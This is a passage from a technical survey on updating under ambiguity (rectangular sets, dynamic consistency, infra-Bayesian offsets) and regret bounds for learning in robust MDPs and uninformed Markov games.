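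A learner that will always switch is in effect following the red plan, so its guaranteed chance of winning, judged in advance, is only $\tfrac13$. If it foresees this, it would prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, because without that information it could bet on "black or yellow" and guarantee a $\tfrac23$ chance.

### Enlarging the set

One response is to change the set of distributions until conditioning no longer causes reversals. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, worked out which sets have this property. Let $N$ be the event "not yellow" and $Y$ the event "yellow". A set of distributions is rectangular for this observation if it contains every combination

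$$m(N)\,p(\cdot\mid N)+m(Y)\,p'(\cdot\mid Y),$$

where $m$, $p$ and $p'$ are members of the set, possibly three different ones. With more observations, the same must hold at every step. This is the (s,a)-rectangularity of robust MDPs carried over to time: any permitted view of the next observation can go with any permitted view of what follows it.

The urn's set is not rectangular. We can take $m$ from the distribution with $x=\tfrac23$, where the ball is certainly not yellow, and $p$ from the one with $x=0$, where a ball that is not yellow is certainly red. Together they give red probability 1, although only a third of the balls are red.

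Every set has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set containing it. In the urn's hull, the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" can each take any value from $\tfrac13$ to 1, independently. In the original set, their product was always $\tfrac13$. Without that constraint, the black plan's advance guarantee falls from $\tfrac23$ to 0, while the red plan's stays at $\tfrac13$. The learner is now consistent, preferring red both before and after the observation, but its best guarantee has dropped to $\tfrac13$, or $\tfrac12$ with a private coin.

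Epstein and Schneider use a milder urn, in which $x$ lies between $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac12$. The hull then lets the probability of red range from 0.2 to 0.56. The black plan's guarantee falls from 0.67 to 0.44, below the red plan's 0.5, so the advance preference for black is again lost.

Their theorem assumes that after every history, the learner ranks plans according to Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for worst-case choice, that every event has positive probability under every distribution in the learner's set, and that the learner's attitude to risk and delay does not change over time. Under these assumptions, its rankings are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the learner updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. Dynamic consistency here means that if two plans, optimal or not, do the same thing now, and one is at least as good as the other after every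 possible next observation, it is also at least as good now.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which information arrives. If the learner first heard whether the ball was red, the urn's original set would already be rectangular, because the probability of red is fixed and every split of the remaining probability is allowed. But one can't require consistency under every order. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* points out that Epstein and Schneider had to restrict the events on which the learner updates, because their form of consistency would otherwise reduce the theory to ordinary expected utility.

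In many problems the hull adds no distributions, because the uncertainty is naturally described step by step. One of Epstein and Schneider's examples is a random walk that goes up or down by 1 at each step, where the probability of going up lies in some interval around $\tfrac12$ and may differ from step to step. They also defend the hull where it does add distributions. They interpret the enlarged set as combining the laws that the learner thinks possible with the learner's practice of reasoning backwards from the end, rather than as a list of those laws alone. But this interpretation doesn't restore the lost guarantee, and they accept that consistency is problematic in the urn example.

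### Keeping the plan

The learner can also follow its original plan and bet on black, for a guarantee of $\tfrac23$. To do this, it needs a way to hold itself to the plan, and the plan must cover every contingency. With 50 yes-or-no observations, a full plan may need about $10^{15}$ entries. A plan alone also does not specify what to do if an unforeseen option appears.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, looked for updated beliefs under which the learner would still follow the plan. Their rules condition only some of the distributions and discard the rest. For the urn, the largest set that works contains the distributions with $x\ge\tfrac13$, under which black is at least as likely as red. After "not yellow", a bet on black guarantees $\tfrac12$, while a bet on red still guarantees only $\tfrac13$, so the learner bets on black as planned.

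They prove that such a rule always exists for a worst-case learner, provided that the observation has positive probability under every distribution and the set of available plans is closed, bounded and convex. However, the rule has to depend on the plan or on the options that were available. To see why, suppose the learner loses on yellow instead of winning. In advance, betting on red guarantees $\tfrac13$ and betting on black guarantees 0, so the plan is to bet on red. After "not yellow", the learner faces the same urn and the same two bets as when yellow won, but the rule has to support the opposite plan.

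A small change to the problem, adapted from Hanany and Klibanoff, prevents the learner from satisfying both plans by keeping only $x=\tfrac13$, which makes red and black equally likely. Instead of betting on a colour, the learner can now choose a ticket that wins with probability 0.6 if the ball is red or black. The best advance plans stay the same. To prefer black to the ticket in the original problem, the learner must keep only distributions that give black a probability of at least 0.6 after "not yellow". To prefer red to the ticket in the other problem, it must keep only those that give red at least 0.6, and no distribution meets both conditions.

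The rules also guarantee only that the chosen plan is not reversed. Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule that produces an ordinary set of distributions can always preserve the ranking of the other available plans as well, or always prevent a strict advance preference from turning into indifference. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives concise algorithms for such updates, so computation is not a serious obstacle.

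### Carrying the excluded branch as an offset

The infra-Bayesian update keeps all the distributions and records what each one implied about the branch that did not occur. It works on a-measures, the combinations of a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$ that make up an infradistribution. Let $L$ be 1 on histories that agree with the observation and 0 on all others, and let $g$ be the payoff that the learner would have received on those other histories. In the form that Aryal and colleagues give, the update is

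$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

The first part deletes the excluded histories without rescaling the rest. The second adds the expected payoff of the excluded histories to the offset. In the urn, every distribution starts with $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$, and $g=1$ because the learner wins on yellow.

| $x$ | Weight left on red | Weight left on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
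|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\tfrac13$ | 0 | $\tfrac23$ | 1 | $\tfrac23$ |
| $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| $\tfrac23$ | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac23$ | 0 | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| Worst case | | | | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac23$ |

Black keeps its value of $\tfrac23$, and red keeps its value of $\tfrac13$. The distribution with $x=0$, which gave black a value of 0 after ordinary conditioning, now has an offset of $\tfrac23$, which comes from the probability it assigned to yellow.

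The general result follows almost directly from the definition. Let $W(f)$ be the advance guarantee of a plan that pays $f$ if the observation occurs and $g$ otherwise. After the update, the worst-case value of $f$ is exactly $W(f)$, because the update only regroups the terms. Normalisation then turns it into

$$\frac{W(f)-W(0)}{W(1)-W(0)}.$$

Neither $W(0)$ nor $W(1)$ depends on $f$, so the formula subtracts a constant and divides by a positive constant. It therefore preserves the advance ranking of all continuations, not just the choice of the best. This doesn't contradict Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility results, because those concern updates that produce an ordinary set of distributions, without scales and offsets. If $W(1)=W(0)$, the formula is undefined, but then nothing the learner does after the observation affects its guarantee.

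In the urn, $W(0)=0$ and $W(1)=1$, so normalising changes nothing. If $x$ is instead between $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac12$, $W(0)$ is $\tfrac16$, and normalising lowers the value of black from 0.67 to 0.6 and the value of red from 0.5 to 0.4. With a single distribution, the formula gives the ordinary conditional expectation, and the offset adds the same amount to every option, so a Bayesian can ignore branches that did not happen.

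The update also lets the learner rank options that were not in the original plan. If someone offers the learner a ticket after "not yellow" that wins with probability 0.7 whether the ball is red or black, its worst-case value is 0.7 and the learner should take it. A ticket that wins with probability 0.6 is worth less than the bet on black. The computation is simple when a set has finitely many corners. The raw update is linear, so it creates no new corners, and Aryal and colleagues' program only has to update the existing ones, which for the urn are $x=0$ and $x=\tfrac23$.

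Economists had already considered assigning payoffs to the excluded branch. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, axiomatised several update rules, including a maximum-likelihood rule that conditions only the distributions under which the observation was most probable. In the urn, that leaves $x=\tfrac23$ and gives the same values as the infra-Bayesian update. This agreement depends on yellow being a win, the best possible payoff. Wang (2003) reports their related result for Choquet expected utility, a model of choice in which probabilities need not be additive. An updated preference stays within that model only if the rule treats the excluded branch as giving the best or the worst possible payoff. Infradistributions form a wider class, so $g$ can be any payoff in between.

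### Should payoffs that can no longer occur matter?

Suppose two learners face the urn, and one holds a ticket that wins if the ball is yellow. Once both learn that the ball is not yellow, the ticket is worthless, and they have the same information and the same two bets. Yet the learner with the ticket bets on black, and the other bets on red. This violates consequentialism, which *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) describes as ignoring the history in the decision tree when choosing.

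This dependence also affects how a learner weighs its hypotheses, so the same observation can count for or against a hypothesis depending on a payoff that the learner can no longer receive. Suppose the learner gives equal prior probability to the urn above and to an urn with exactly 30 balls of each colour. An infra-Bayesian update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's own $W(1)-W(0)$, which replaces the probability of the observation, and then normalises the weights. If yellow wins, this factor is 1 for the ambiguous urn and $\tfrac23$ for the known one, so the weight of the ambiguous urn rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If yellow loses, the factors are $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, and its weight falls to 0.33.

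Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that such behaviour is a reason to reject the whole approach. In their view, treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to either being swayed by irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information, both of which most economists would call absurd. In the urn example, a learner that respects its plan lets the worthless ticket affect its choice, and one that conditions each distribution separately would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

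Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these trade-offs arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn example, someone who plans to bet on black when yellow wins and on red when yellow loses cannot carry out both plans while treating the two situations alike after "not yellow". A worst-case learner therefore has to give up its advance preferences, its consistency or its indifference to excluded branches. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that dynamic consistency also requires a condition similar to rectangularity in a model that averages over the distributions with more weight on the unfavourable ones.

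Giving up indifference to excluded branches seems the most reasonable choice for a learner meant to meet a guarantee. Guarantees such as regret bounds apply to the whole policy, from before the first observation, and in the urn example ignoring the excluded branch halves the guarantee. The weights on hypotheses are also less strange if read as measures of how much is at stake under each hypothesis rather than as degrees of belief. But the objection still matters to anyone who wants the updated set to describe what the evidence supports. The update can also take as much planning as a complete policy, because to compute $g$ the learner must know what it would have done in the branches it did not enter and what that would have been worth.

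### Why the robust Bellman recursion needs no offsets

If a set is rectangular, the learner can forget about excluded branches without becoming inconsistent. Nature's choices after "not yellow" are then independent of its choices after "yellow", so the advance guarantee splits up:

$$W(f)=\min_m\big[m(N)\,F+m(Y)\,G\big].$$

Here $F$ is the guarantee of $f$ after "not yellow", with each distribution conditioned separately, and $G$ is the guarantee after "yellow". $W(f)$ depends on the continuation $f$ only through $F$, and raising $F$ never lowers $W(f)$. The learner can therefore find the best continuation in each branch separately and then combine the results.

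Dynamic programming repeats this at every step. For a fixed policy in a supra-MDP, nature may choose any member of $T(s,a)$ after any history, so the resulting distributions over histories form a rectangular set. Epstein and Schneider's recursion for such sets, written for losses, computes the expected current loss plus discounted future loss under each permitted next-step distribution and takes the highest value. This is the robust Bellman recursion with the policy held fixed. It needs only the current state, because a record of other branches could not change the decision.

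A product of local sets doesn't ensure this if nature must use the same kernel throughout. In the earlier example of two attempts with one unknown success chance, the rectangular hull lets nature choose the chance again before each attempt, which raised the worst-case expected loss from 0.50 to 0.80. The hull leaves the best worst-case loss unchanged only over an infinite discounted run.

When the set is not rectangular, the recursion still runs, but it computes the value for the set's rectangular hull. In the urn example, it therefore leads to the bet on red, which guarantees half as much as the bet on black. Finding the best plan for the original set can be much harder, and is NP-hard for general sets of kernels.

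## Learning which uncertainty set is true

A learner that doesn't know its uncertainty set can't determine it from data alone. If a machine breaks down in half its runs for a thousand episodes, the breakdown probability may be fixed at 0.5, or nature may be free to choose any value from 0.2 to 0.8 and have chosen 0.5 so far. The learner therefore aims for low minimax-value regret under every set that allows nature's actual choices.

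### Sampling from the centre of a known ball

Most research on reinforcement learning in robust MDPs avoids this difficulty by assuming that each local set is a ball around a central distribution, and that the training data come from the MDP that uses these central distributions, which together are called the nominal kernel. The usual motivation is a robot that trains in a simulator and then has to work in a slightly different physical environment. Appel and Kosoy describe both assumptions in order to drop them.

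Learning is then mostly estimation. Suppose an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability in the simulator, and the real probability is within 0.1 of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 simulated attempts are enough to estimate the simulator's probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The learner then also knows both ends of the interval for the real probability to within 0.01, and only planning remains. But the person who built the model chose the radius of 0.1, and simulated data cannot show whether it is right.

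A learner without a simulator sees only what nature chose. In 2013, Lim, Xu and Mannor studied learning from the actual robust MDP in the narrow case where each local set is either a single distribution or equal to a set the learner already knows.

### V-learning

To achieve sublinear minimax-value regret when the opponent's actions are hidden, Tian and colleagues use a version of V-learning, an algorithm that Bai, Jin and Yu introduced in 2020 for training two players together. The learner can't estimate the transition function even from infinitely many episodes, because the next state depends on an action it never observes. V-learning instead keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the remaining loss from each state, and runs a separate bandit algorithm over the actions there. On the $t$-th visit to $s$, it does the following:

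1. It draws an action $a$ from the state's current distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$, and observes the loss $\ell$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It updates the estimate to $(1-\alpha_t)V(s)+\alpha_t\big(\ell+V(s')-\beta_t\big)$. The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$ and keeps the estimate at or below the minimax value with high probability.
3. It gives the bandit algorithm the loss estimate $\big(H_s-\text{return}\big)/(\pi(a\mid s)+\eta_t)$ for the chosen action and 0 for the others, where the numerator is simply $\ell+V(s')$ when stated in losses. The bandit algorithm then shifts probability towards actions with low weighted average losses.

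 Here $H_s$ is the number of steps left from $s$, and the return is that number minus $\ell+V(s')$.

The learner uses $V$ only as feedback for earlier states, never to choose an action directly. The algorithm keeps no entries for the opponent's actions, so neither its regret nor its running time depends on how many there are. For example, ten opponents with four actions each have about a million joint actions, but the regret bound is the same as for one opponent.

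The weights are $\alpha_t=(GH+1)/(GH+t)$ for some $G\ge1$. A plain average would use $1/t$. With these weights, the latest $1/(GH+1)$ of the visits to a state carry about 63% of the total weight, so a larger $G$ means faster forgetting. With $n=S/H$ states at each step, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{GH^5nAT}+\frac{HT}{G}+H^2n,$$

ignoring logarithms. The middle term comes from counting each observation slightly too often. Over all later updates, an observed loss has a total weight of about $1+1/(GH)$. The remaining loss can be as high as $H$, so the surplus is up to $1/G$ per step, or $HT/G$ over all episodes. Bai and colleagues used $G=1$, which makes this term linear in $T$. A larger $G$ reduces it but leaves fewer visits to average over, which raises the first term. If $T$ is at least $H^3nA$, the best choice is $G=(T/nA)^{1/3}/H$, and the regret is of order $H^2(nA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

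In the running example with $H=10$, $S=100$, $A=4$ and a million episodes, $G$ is about 2.9 and the latest 3% of visits receive most of the weight. The bound is 3.4 million, or 3.4 per episode, compared with a largest possible loss of 10 per episode.

V-learning can lose less than the minimax value against a weak opponent. The proof bounds the gap between the learner's losses and its own estimates, and Tian and colleagues point out that these estimates can stay well below the minimax value if the opponent never plays its best.

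### Why local estimates lag

*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why V-learning has trouble getting below $T^{2/3}$ regret. Suppose each of a million episodes passes through the same state at the second step. The loss there is 0 in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000. After $j$ episodes with loss 1, the average loss is $j/(990{,}000+j)$, which never exceeds 0.01. The estimates passed back to the first step over the last 10,000 episodes therefore add up to at most 100, while the true loss is 10,000. If another first action avoided the state, the learner would have almost no reason to switch to that action.

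Forgetting faster shortens the lag but discards data. If the estimates cover a window of $W$ episodes, slow adaptation adds about $W$ to the regret. Relearning the actions in each window adds about $\sqrt W$ per window, or $T/\sqrt W$ over all $T$ episodes. The two terms are equal at $W=T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 episodes here, and each then adds about 10,000.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for a version of V-learning. This version divides the visits to each state into epochs of growing length and starts a new bandit algorithm in each epoch. For every fixed growth rate, some two-step game gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, even though the opponent changes its policy at most once. If the epochs grow quickly, the hard game has a risky state whose value drops in the middle of a long epoch. If they grow slowly, the hard game has three actions, one slightly worse than the others,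 and the restarts keep erasing the evidence about which action is worse. The bound applies only to this version of V-learning, so a learner that coordinates its estimates across states might still do better.

### Models that leave nature a choice

Appel and Kosoy instead compare whole models. In each round, the learner makes a decision $a$ and observes an outcome. A model $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ of outcome distributions to each decision, and it is true if nature's distribution always lies in that set. Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst-case expected loss of $a$ under $M$, and let $v^M$ be its minimum over all decisions. As with causal laws, regret under $M$ is measured by comparing the learner's worst-case total loss with the minimax benchmark, which here is $Tv^M$. In episodic reinforcement learning, a round is an episode, a decision is a policy and an outcome is a trajectory.

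A learner with low regret under every model in a class also does better when nature is less adversarial than the worst case. In the guessing game of the first section, suppose nature gives $a$ a loss of 0 with probability at least ⅔ in every round. The model that places no restrictions on nature is true, and the coin-tosser achieves its minimax value of ½. Suppose the class also contains the model in which $a$ has a loss of 1 with probability at most ⅓. This model is also true, but its minimax value is ⅓, so the coin-tosser has a regret of $T/6$ under it. To have low regret under both models, a learner needs an average loss not much above ⅓.

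The learner does not need to be certain that nature will stay mild. If nature turns hostile, the second model is false and its guarantee no longer holds, but the first model is still true, so the average loss over the whole run is at most about ½.

### When an estimate fits a model

Learning requires a way to measure how well an estimate fits a model. An ordinary distance is unsuitable because it penalises a model for allowing more than what happened. Appel and Kosoy use the asymmetric distance

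$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\,\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu),$$

which is zero whenever $\Psi$ is contained in $\Phi$. For single distributions they use the Hellinger distance, given by $D^2(\mu,\nu)=\tfrac12\sum_o\big(\sqrt{\mu(o)}-\sqrt{\nu(o)}\big)^2$.

Suppose a coin's estimated probability of heads is 0.5, and a model allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The distance from the estimate to the model is zero because the model allows 0.5, but the distance from the model to the estimate is about 0.07 because the model also allows 0.4 and 0.6.

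### The decision-estimation coefficient

A good decision has a low expected loss or provides information that separates the models. Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in 2021 to measure how well a learner can combine the two when each model gives a single distribution. The version for credal models, which Appel and Kosoy call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, is

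$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[f^{\bar M}(a)-v^M\big]\;:\;\mathbb E\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the current estimate. The learner draws its decision $a$ from $p$, and $\mu$ assigns models weights that sum to at most 1. Both expectations are over $a$ and $M$. The constraint limits the maximum to models that the learner could hardly distinguish from the estimate through its decisions.

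Suppose a bandit has $A$ actions and the estimate gives each an expected loss of ½. In each model in the class, one action has an expected loss of at most $\tfrac12-\Delta$, for some $\Delta$, and the losses of the others are unconstrained. The squared distance from the estimate is about $\Delta^2/2$ for that action and zero for the others. If the learner chooses uniformly, the average squared distance is $\Delta^2/(2A)$, so the constraint allows $\Delta$ up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{2A}$. This is also the regret in a single round, so the coefficient for this estimate is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2A}$. If the learner chose some action less often, the constraint would allow a larger $\Delta$ for that action.

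The weights make the cutoff gradual. A model at a squared distance of $2\varepsilon^2$ from the estimate can have a weight of ½, so half of its regret counts. The coefficient therefore limits the regret even under models somewhat beyond the cutoff.

### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm that uses this coefficient is E2D (estimations to decisions). It needs an estimator with two properties. The total expected squared distance from its estimates to any true model must be at most some $\beta$, and its estimates must understate the losses by at most some $\alpha$ in total. Both bounds must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. In each round, E2D does the following:

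1. It gets an estimate $\hat M_t$ from the outcomes so far.
2. It finds the distribution $p_t$ that attains the minimum in the coefficient, with $\varepsilon^2=\beta/T$, counting only the models it has not yet rejected.
3. It draws a decision from $p_t$ and observes the outcome.
4. It rejects every model whose total squared distance from the estimates exceeds $\beta$.

The regret bound is short to derive. In each round, the regret under a true model is the gap between the estimated loss and $v^M$, plus the amount by which the estimate understated the loss. If the squared distance in round $t$ is $d_t^2$, the first part is at most $\max(1,d_t^2/\varepsilon^2)$ times the coefficient. These factors add up to at most $T+\beta/\varepsilon^2=2T$. The total regret is therefore at most

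$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is now the largest coefficient over all estimates, and the last term covers the cases in which the estimator fails.

If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, as in the bandit example, the first term grows as $\sqrt T$ for a fixed $\beta$. If the coefficient shrinks only as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the first term grows as $T^{3/4}$. Appel and Kosoy also prove a weaker lower bound, which in the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ case shows only that regret must grow at least roughly as $\sqrt T$. This bound is still enough to determine which classes are learnable at some rate $T^q$ with $q<1$, provided that a suitable estimator exists. A class is learnable at such a rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, but not if it shrinks more slowly than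 every power.

### An estimator that works like a betting market

An estimator can be consistent with a true model and still underestimate the loss. Suppose that under a true model, an action's expected loss is at most 0.3. Nature keeps the loss at 0.2, and the estimator predicts 0.1 in every round. The distance from the estimate to the model is always zero, but the estimate is always 0.1 too low. This can't happen with single-valued models, because an estimate close to the true distribution also has nearly the right expected loss.

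Appel and Kosoy's robust universal estimator avoids both kinds of error by simulating a betting market. Each model has a bettor who bets against the market whenever the market's prediction lies outside the model's credal set. Another bettor, the pessimist, always bets that losses will be higher than predicted. The algorithm sets the market's prediction so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. Because total wealth is fixed, no bettor can keep profiting reliably, so the market can't keep making errors that a bettor could exploit.

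After an outcome $o$, the wealth of a model's bettor changes by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(o)}{\hat M(o)}}+D^2(\hat M\to M),$$

where $\mu$ is the member of the model's credal set closest to the market's prediction $\hat M$. Suppose the market gives heads a probability of 0.5, and a model requires at least 0.8. The bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.32 on heads and 0.68 on tails. If the market is right, these average to 1. If the model is right, the bettor gains at least 19% on average.

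Each round multiplies the pessimist's wealth by $1+\kappa(\text{observed loss}-\text{predicted loss})$, where $\kappa$ is about 0.0008 for a million rounds. The bets are small because the pessimist needs to profit only from errors that persist.

For a finite class of $N$ models, this gives $\beta=\ln(2N/\delta)$ and $\alpha$ of order $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}$. With a million models and $\delta=0.001$, $\beta$ is 21.4. If the coefficient of a ten-action bandit is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{20}$ for every estimate, the first term of the regret bound is about 41,000 over a million rounds. The other two terms add about 7,400.

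For an infinite class, the estimator picks a finite list of models such that every model in the class is close to one on the list. It then enlarges each listed model's credal sets to include all distributions within a small distance of them. If a model in the class is true, the enlarged version of a listed model close to it is also true. This step relies on models being allowed to use credal sets, since enlarging even a single distribution produces a set.

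### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* had already proved a $\sqrt T$ rate for a class in which linear equations define the credal sets. The coefficients of the equations depend linearly on an unknown parameter with $Z$ dimensions. If there are $W$ equations for each action, Kosoy's bound is of order

$$Z^2\Big(\frac1{\text{sine}}+1\Big)R\sqrt{WT}.$$

$R$ is similar to a condition number, and the sine measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of probability distributions. If the angle is small, a distribution can nearly satisfy the equations but be far from every distribution that satisfies them exactly. An estimate can then look almost right while its worst-case loss is far from the true value.

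Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor $Z^2$ to $Z$, which divides the bound by ten for a ten-dimensional parameter. Neither bound depends on the number of actions or outcomes.

### The bound for robust MDPs

In an episodic robust MDP, Appel and Kosoy measure the fit between an estimate and a model by adding up squared distances between next-step distributions along the trajectory. They assume that each step has $n$ states, and that nature has some permitted behaviour that keeps the expected total reward from every state at or below 1. To bound the coefficient, they first put a price $\gamma$ on squared distance and then choose the best price:

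$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon\le\min_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\frac{2(HnA+1)}{\gamma}+\gamma\varepsilon^2\Big\}=2\sqrt{2(HnA+1)}\;\varepsilon.$$

The bound is linear in $\varepsilon$, as a $\sqrt T$ rate requires. The first term in braces comes from treating each state at each step as a small bandit problem. A state that the policy visits with probability 0.01 provides a hundredth of the information, which makes its bandit problem a hundred times harder. But only a hundredth of its regret counts toward the episode's total, so the two effects cancel and every state contributes equally.

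The class of all robust MDPs has infinitely many dimensions, so the estimator works with much simpler models. Each of these models specifies one recommended action for each state and requires that, under that action, the expected loss plus some function of the next state is at most a constant. It does not constrain the effects of any other action.

The robust Bellman recursion shows why this is enough. In the earlier example, a machine turns faulty with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 when it runs. At step 2, the recommended action is to run a working machine. The worst-case remaining loss is 0.42, and a faulty machine incurs a loss of 0.6 at step 3, so the inequality is $0.6\cdot P(\text{faulty})\le0.42$. The inequality keeps the upper limit of 0.7 but drops the lower limit of 0.4, which the worst-case plan never uses. The simpler model is true whenever the original is and has the same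 minimax value, so low regret under the simpler model is also low regret under the original.

With these models, $\beta$ is of order $Hn^2$, ignoring logarithms. Multiplying $T$ by the coefficient gives

$$T\cdot\sqrt{HnA}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{Hn^2}{T}}=H\sqrt{n^3AT}.$$

The learner doesn't need to know the uncertainty set, and nature may choose from it differently after every history.

### Empirical Nash-value regret

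The minimax value of a game allows for every policy the opponent could use, including policies it never uses. In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, proposed a benchmark that depends on what the opponent did. The empirical Nash value comes from the usual backward recursion, except that at each state the opponent may choose only among the action distributions it used there in some episode:

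$$V^{\mathrm{emp}}_h(s)=\min_x\max_{\nu\in\{\nu^1(s),\dots,\nu^T(s)\}}\mathbb E_{a\sim x,\,b\sim\nu}\big[\ell_h(s,a,b)+V^{\mathrm{emp}}_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

Empirical Nash-value regret is the learner's total loss minus the sum of the empirical Nash values at the initial states. It is at least as large as minimax-value regret, and it equals hindsight regret if the opponent never changes its policy.

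If the opponent in the guessing game makes $a$ free with probability ⅔ in every episode, the empirical Nash value is ⅓, and the coin-tosser's regret is again $T/6$. But the benchmark is sensitive to rare behaviour. If the opponent instead makes $b$ free with probability ⅔ in just one episode out of a million, the empirical Nash value rises to ½ for every episode, and the coin-tosser's regret falls to zero.

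The February algorithm adjusts how quickly the epochs of V-learning grow, and restarts when the opponent seems to have changed. Its regret is of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt T+(CT)^{1/3},\;\sqrt{LT}\big\},$$

leaving out factors that depend on $H$, $S$ and $A$. $C$ measures how much the opponent's policies vary, and $L$ is the number of times the opponent switches policy. Neither has to be known in advance. With ten switches in a million episodes, the second expression is about 3,200, compared with 10,000 for $T^{2/3}$. Against an opponent that varies as much as possible, the rate is still $T^{2/3}$.

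### Removing the lag

The November algorithm of Liu and colleagues achieves $\sqrt T$ regret against every opponent. It keeps many fixed tables, each listing a predicted remaining loss for every state, instead of one changing estimate per state. It gives each table a weight and learns a distribution over actions for each combination of table and state.

The algorithm evaluates a table $v$ using the Bellman residual $\ell+v(s')-v(s)$ at each step. A positive residual means the table predicted too little loss from $s$. All tables predict 0 at the initial state, so a table's residuals over an episode add up to the actual loss.

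In the earlier example, a state starts to cost 1 after 990,000 episodes. From the first costly episode onwards, a table that predicts 0 for that state has residuals of 0 and 1 at the two steps, and a table that predicts 1 has residuals of 1 and 0. Both total 1 per episode, so the feedback over the costly period adds up to 10,000, as it should, instead of at most 100.

Mixing the tables with the same weights in every state could make the feedback understate the learner's loss again. A table's action distribution tends to lead to states where that table predicts a low loss, but the other tables may predict a higher loss there. The prediction that justified an action could therefore be much lower than the average prediction at the next state.

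The algorithm corrects this by giving more weight in each state to tables that predict a low loss there. If it put all the weight on the table with the lowest prediction, the feedback would never understate the loss. But that table may have a tiny overall weight, and dividing by a tiny weight makes the feedback very noisy. The algorithm therefore chooses the local weights to minimise the sum of the understatement and the noise under the worst possible transition kernel. It has to consider every kernel because the opponent may have an action it has never used.

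With a learning rate $\lambda$, this sum is at most of order $AS\lambda$ per episode, for losses scaled to a total of at most 1. Finding the right table and action distributions costs about $HS/\lambda$ overall, ignoring logarithms. Balancing $HS/\lambda$ against $AS\lambda T$ gives $S\sqrt{HAT}$, and undoing the scaling multiplies this by $H$. The empirical Nash-value regret is therefore of order

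$$H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$$

with high probability, even if the opponent adapts to the learner. The lower bound of $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for ordinary MDPs applies here too, so the dependence on $T$ and $A$ is optimal up to logarithms. A gap of $\sqrt{HS}$ remains, which is a factor of about 32 in the running example.

### Comparing the guarantees

Appel and Kosoy treat the games of Tian and colleagues as a special case and present their bound as an improvement. Liu and colleagues object that the benchmarks differ. In Appel and Kosoy's robust MDPs, nature chooses after seeing the learner's action, while in the games both sides move at once. In the guessing game, letting nature move second raises the learner's minimax loss from ½ to 1. Appel and Kosoy's guarantee therefore holds against a stronger adversary, but it can be easier to meet because the benchmark loss can be higher.

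Their benchmark resembles the empirical Nash value in another respect. Their bound holds for every true robust MDP, including the smallest one that allows everything nature might do. If nature always uses the same kernel, this model is an ordinary MDP, and the regret under it is hindsight regret.

The rates are also in different units. Appel and Kosoy count the states at each step and bound the total reward by 1. If every step has $S/H$ states and losses can reach 1 per step, their bound becomes $\sqrt{HS^3AT}$, and Tian and colleagues' bound becomes $H^{5/3}(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The table gives the resulting regret per episode in the running example, where the largest possible loss is 10. The values again omit constants and logarithms.

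| Algorithm | Nature's move | Regret | Per episode, $T=10^6$ | Per episode, $T=10^9$ | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | simultaneous | $H^{5/3}(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 3.4 | 0.34 | yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | after the action | $\sqrt{HS^3AT}$ | 6.3 | 0.20 | no |
| Liu and colleagues, November | simultaneous | $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$ | 6.3 | 0.20 | no |

The last two bounds are equal here only because $S=H^2$. With more states, the November bound is lower. At a million episodes, the older $T^{2/3}$ bound is lower than both, and the $\sqrt T$ bounds become lower than it only after about 40 million episodes.

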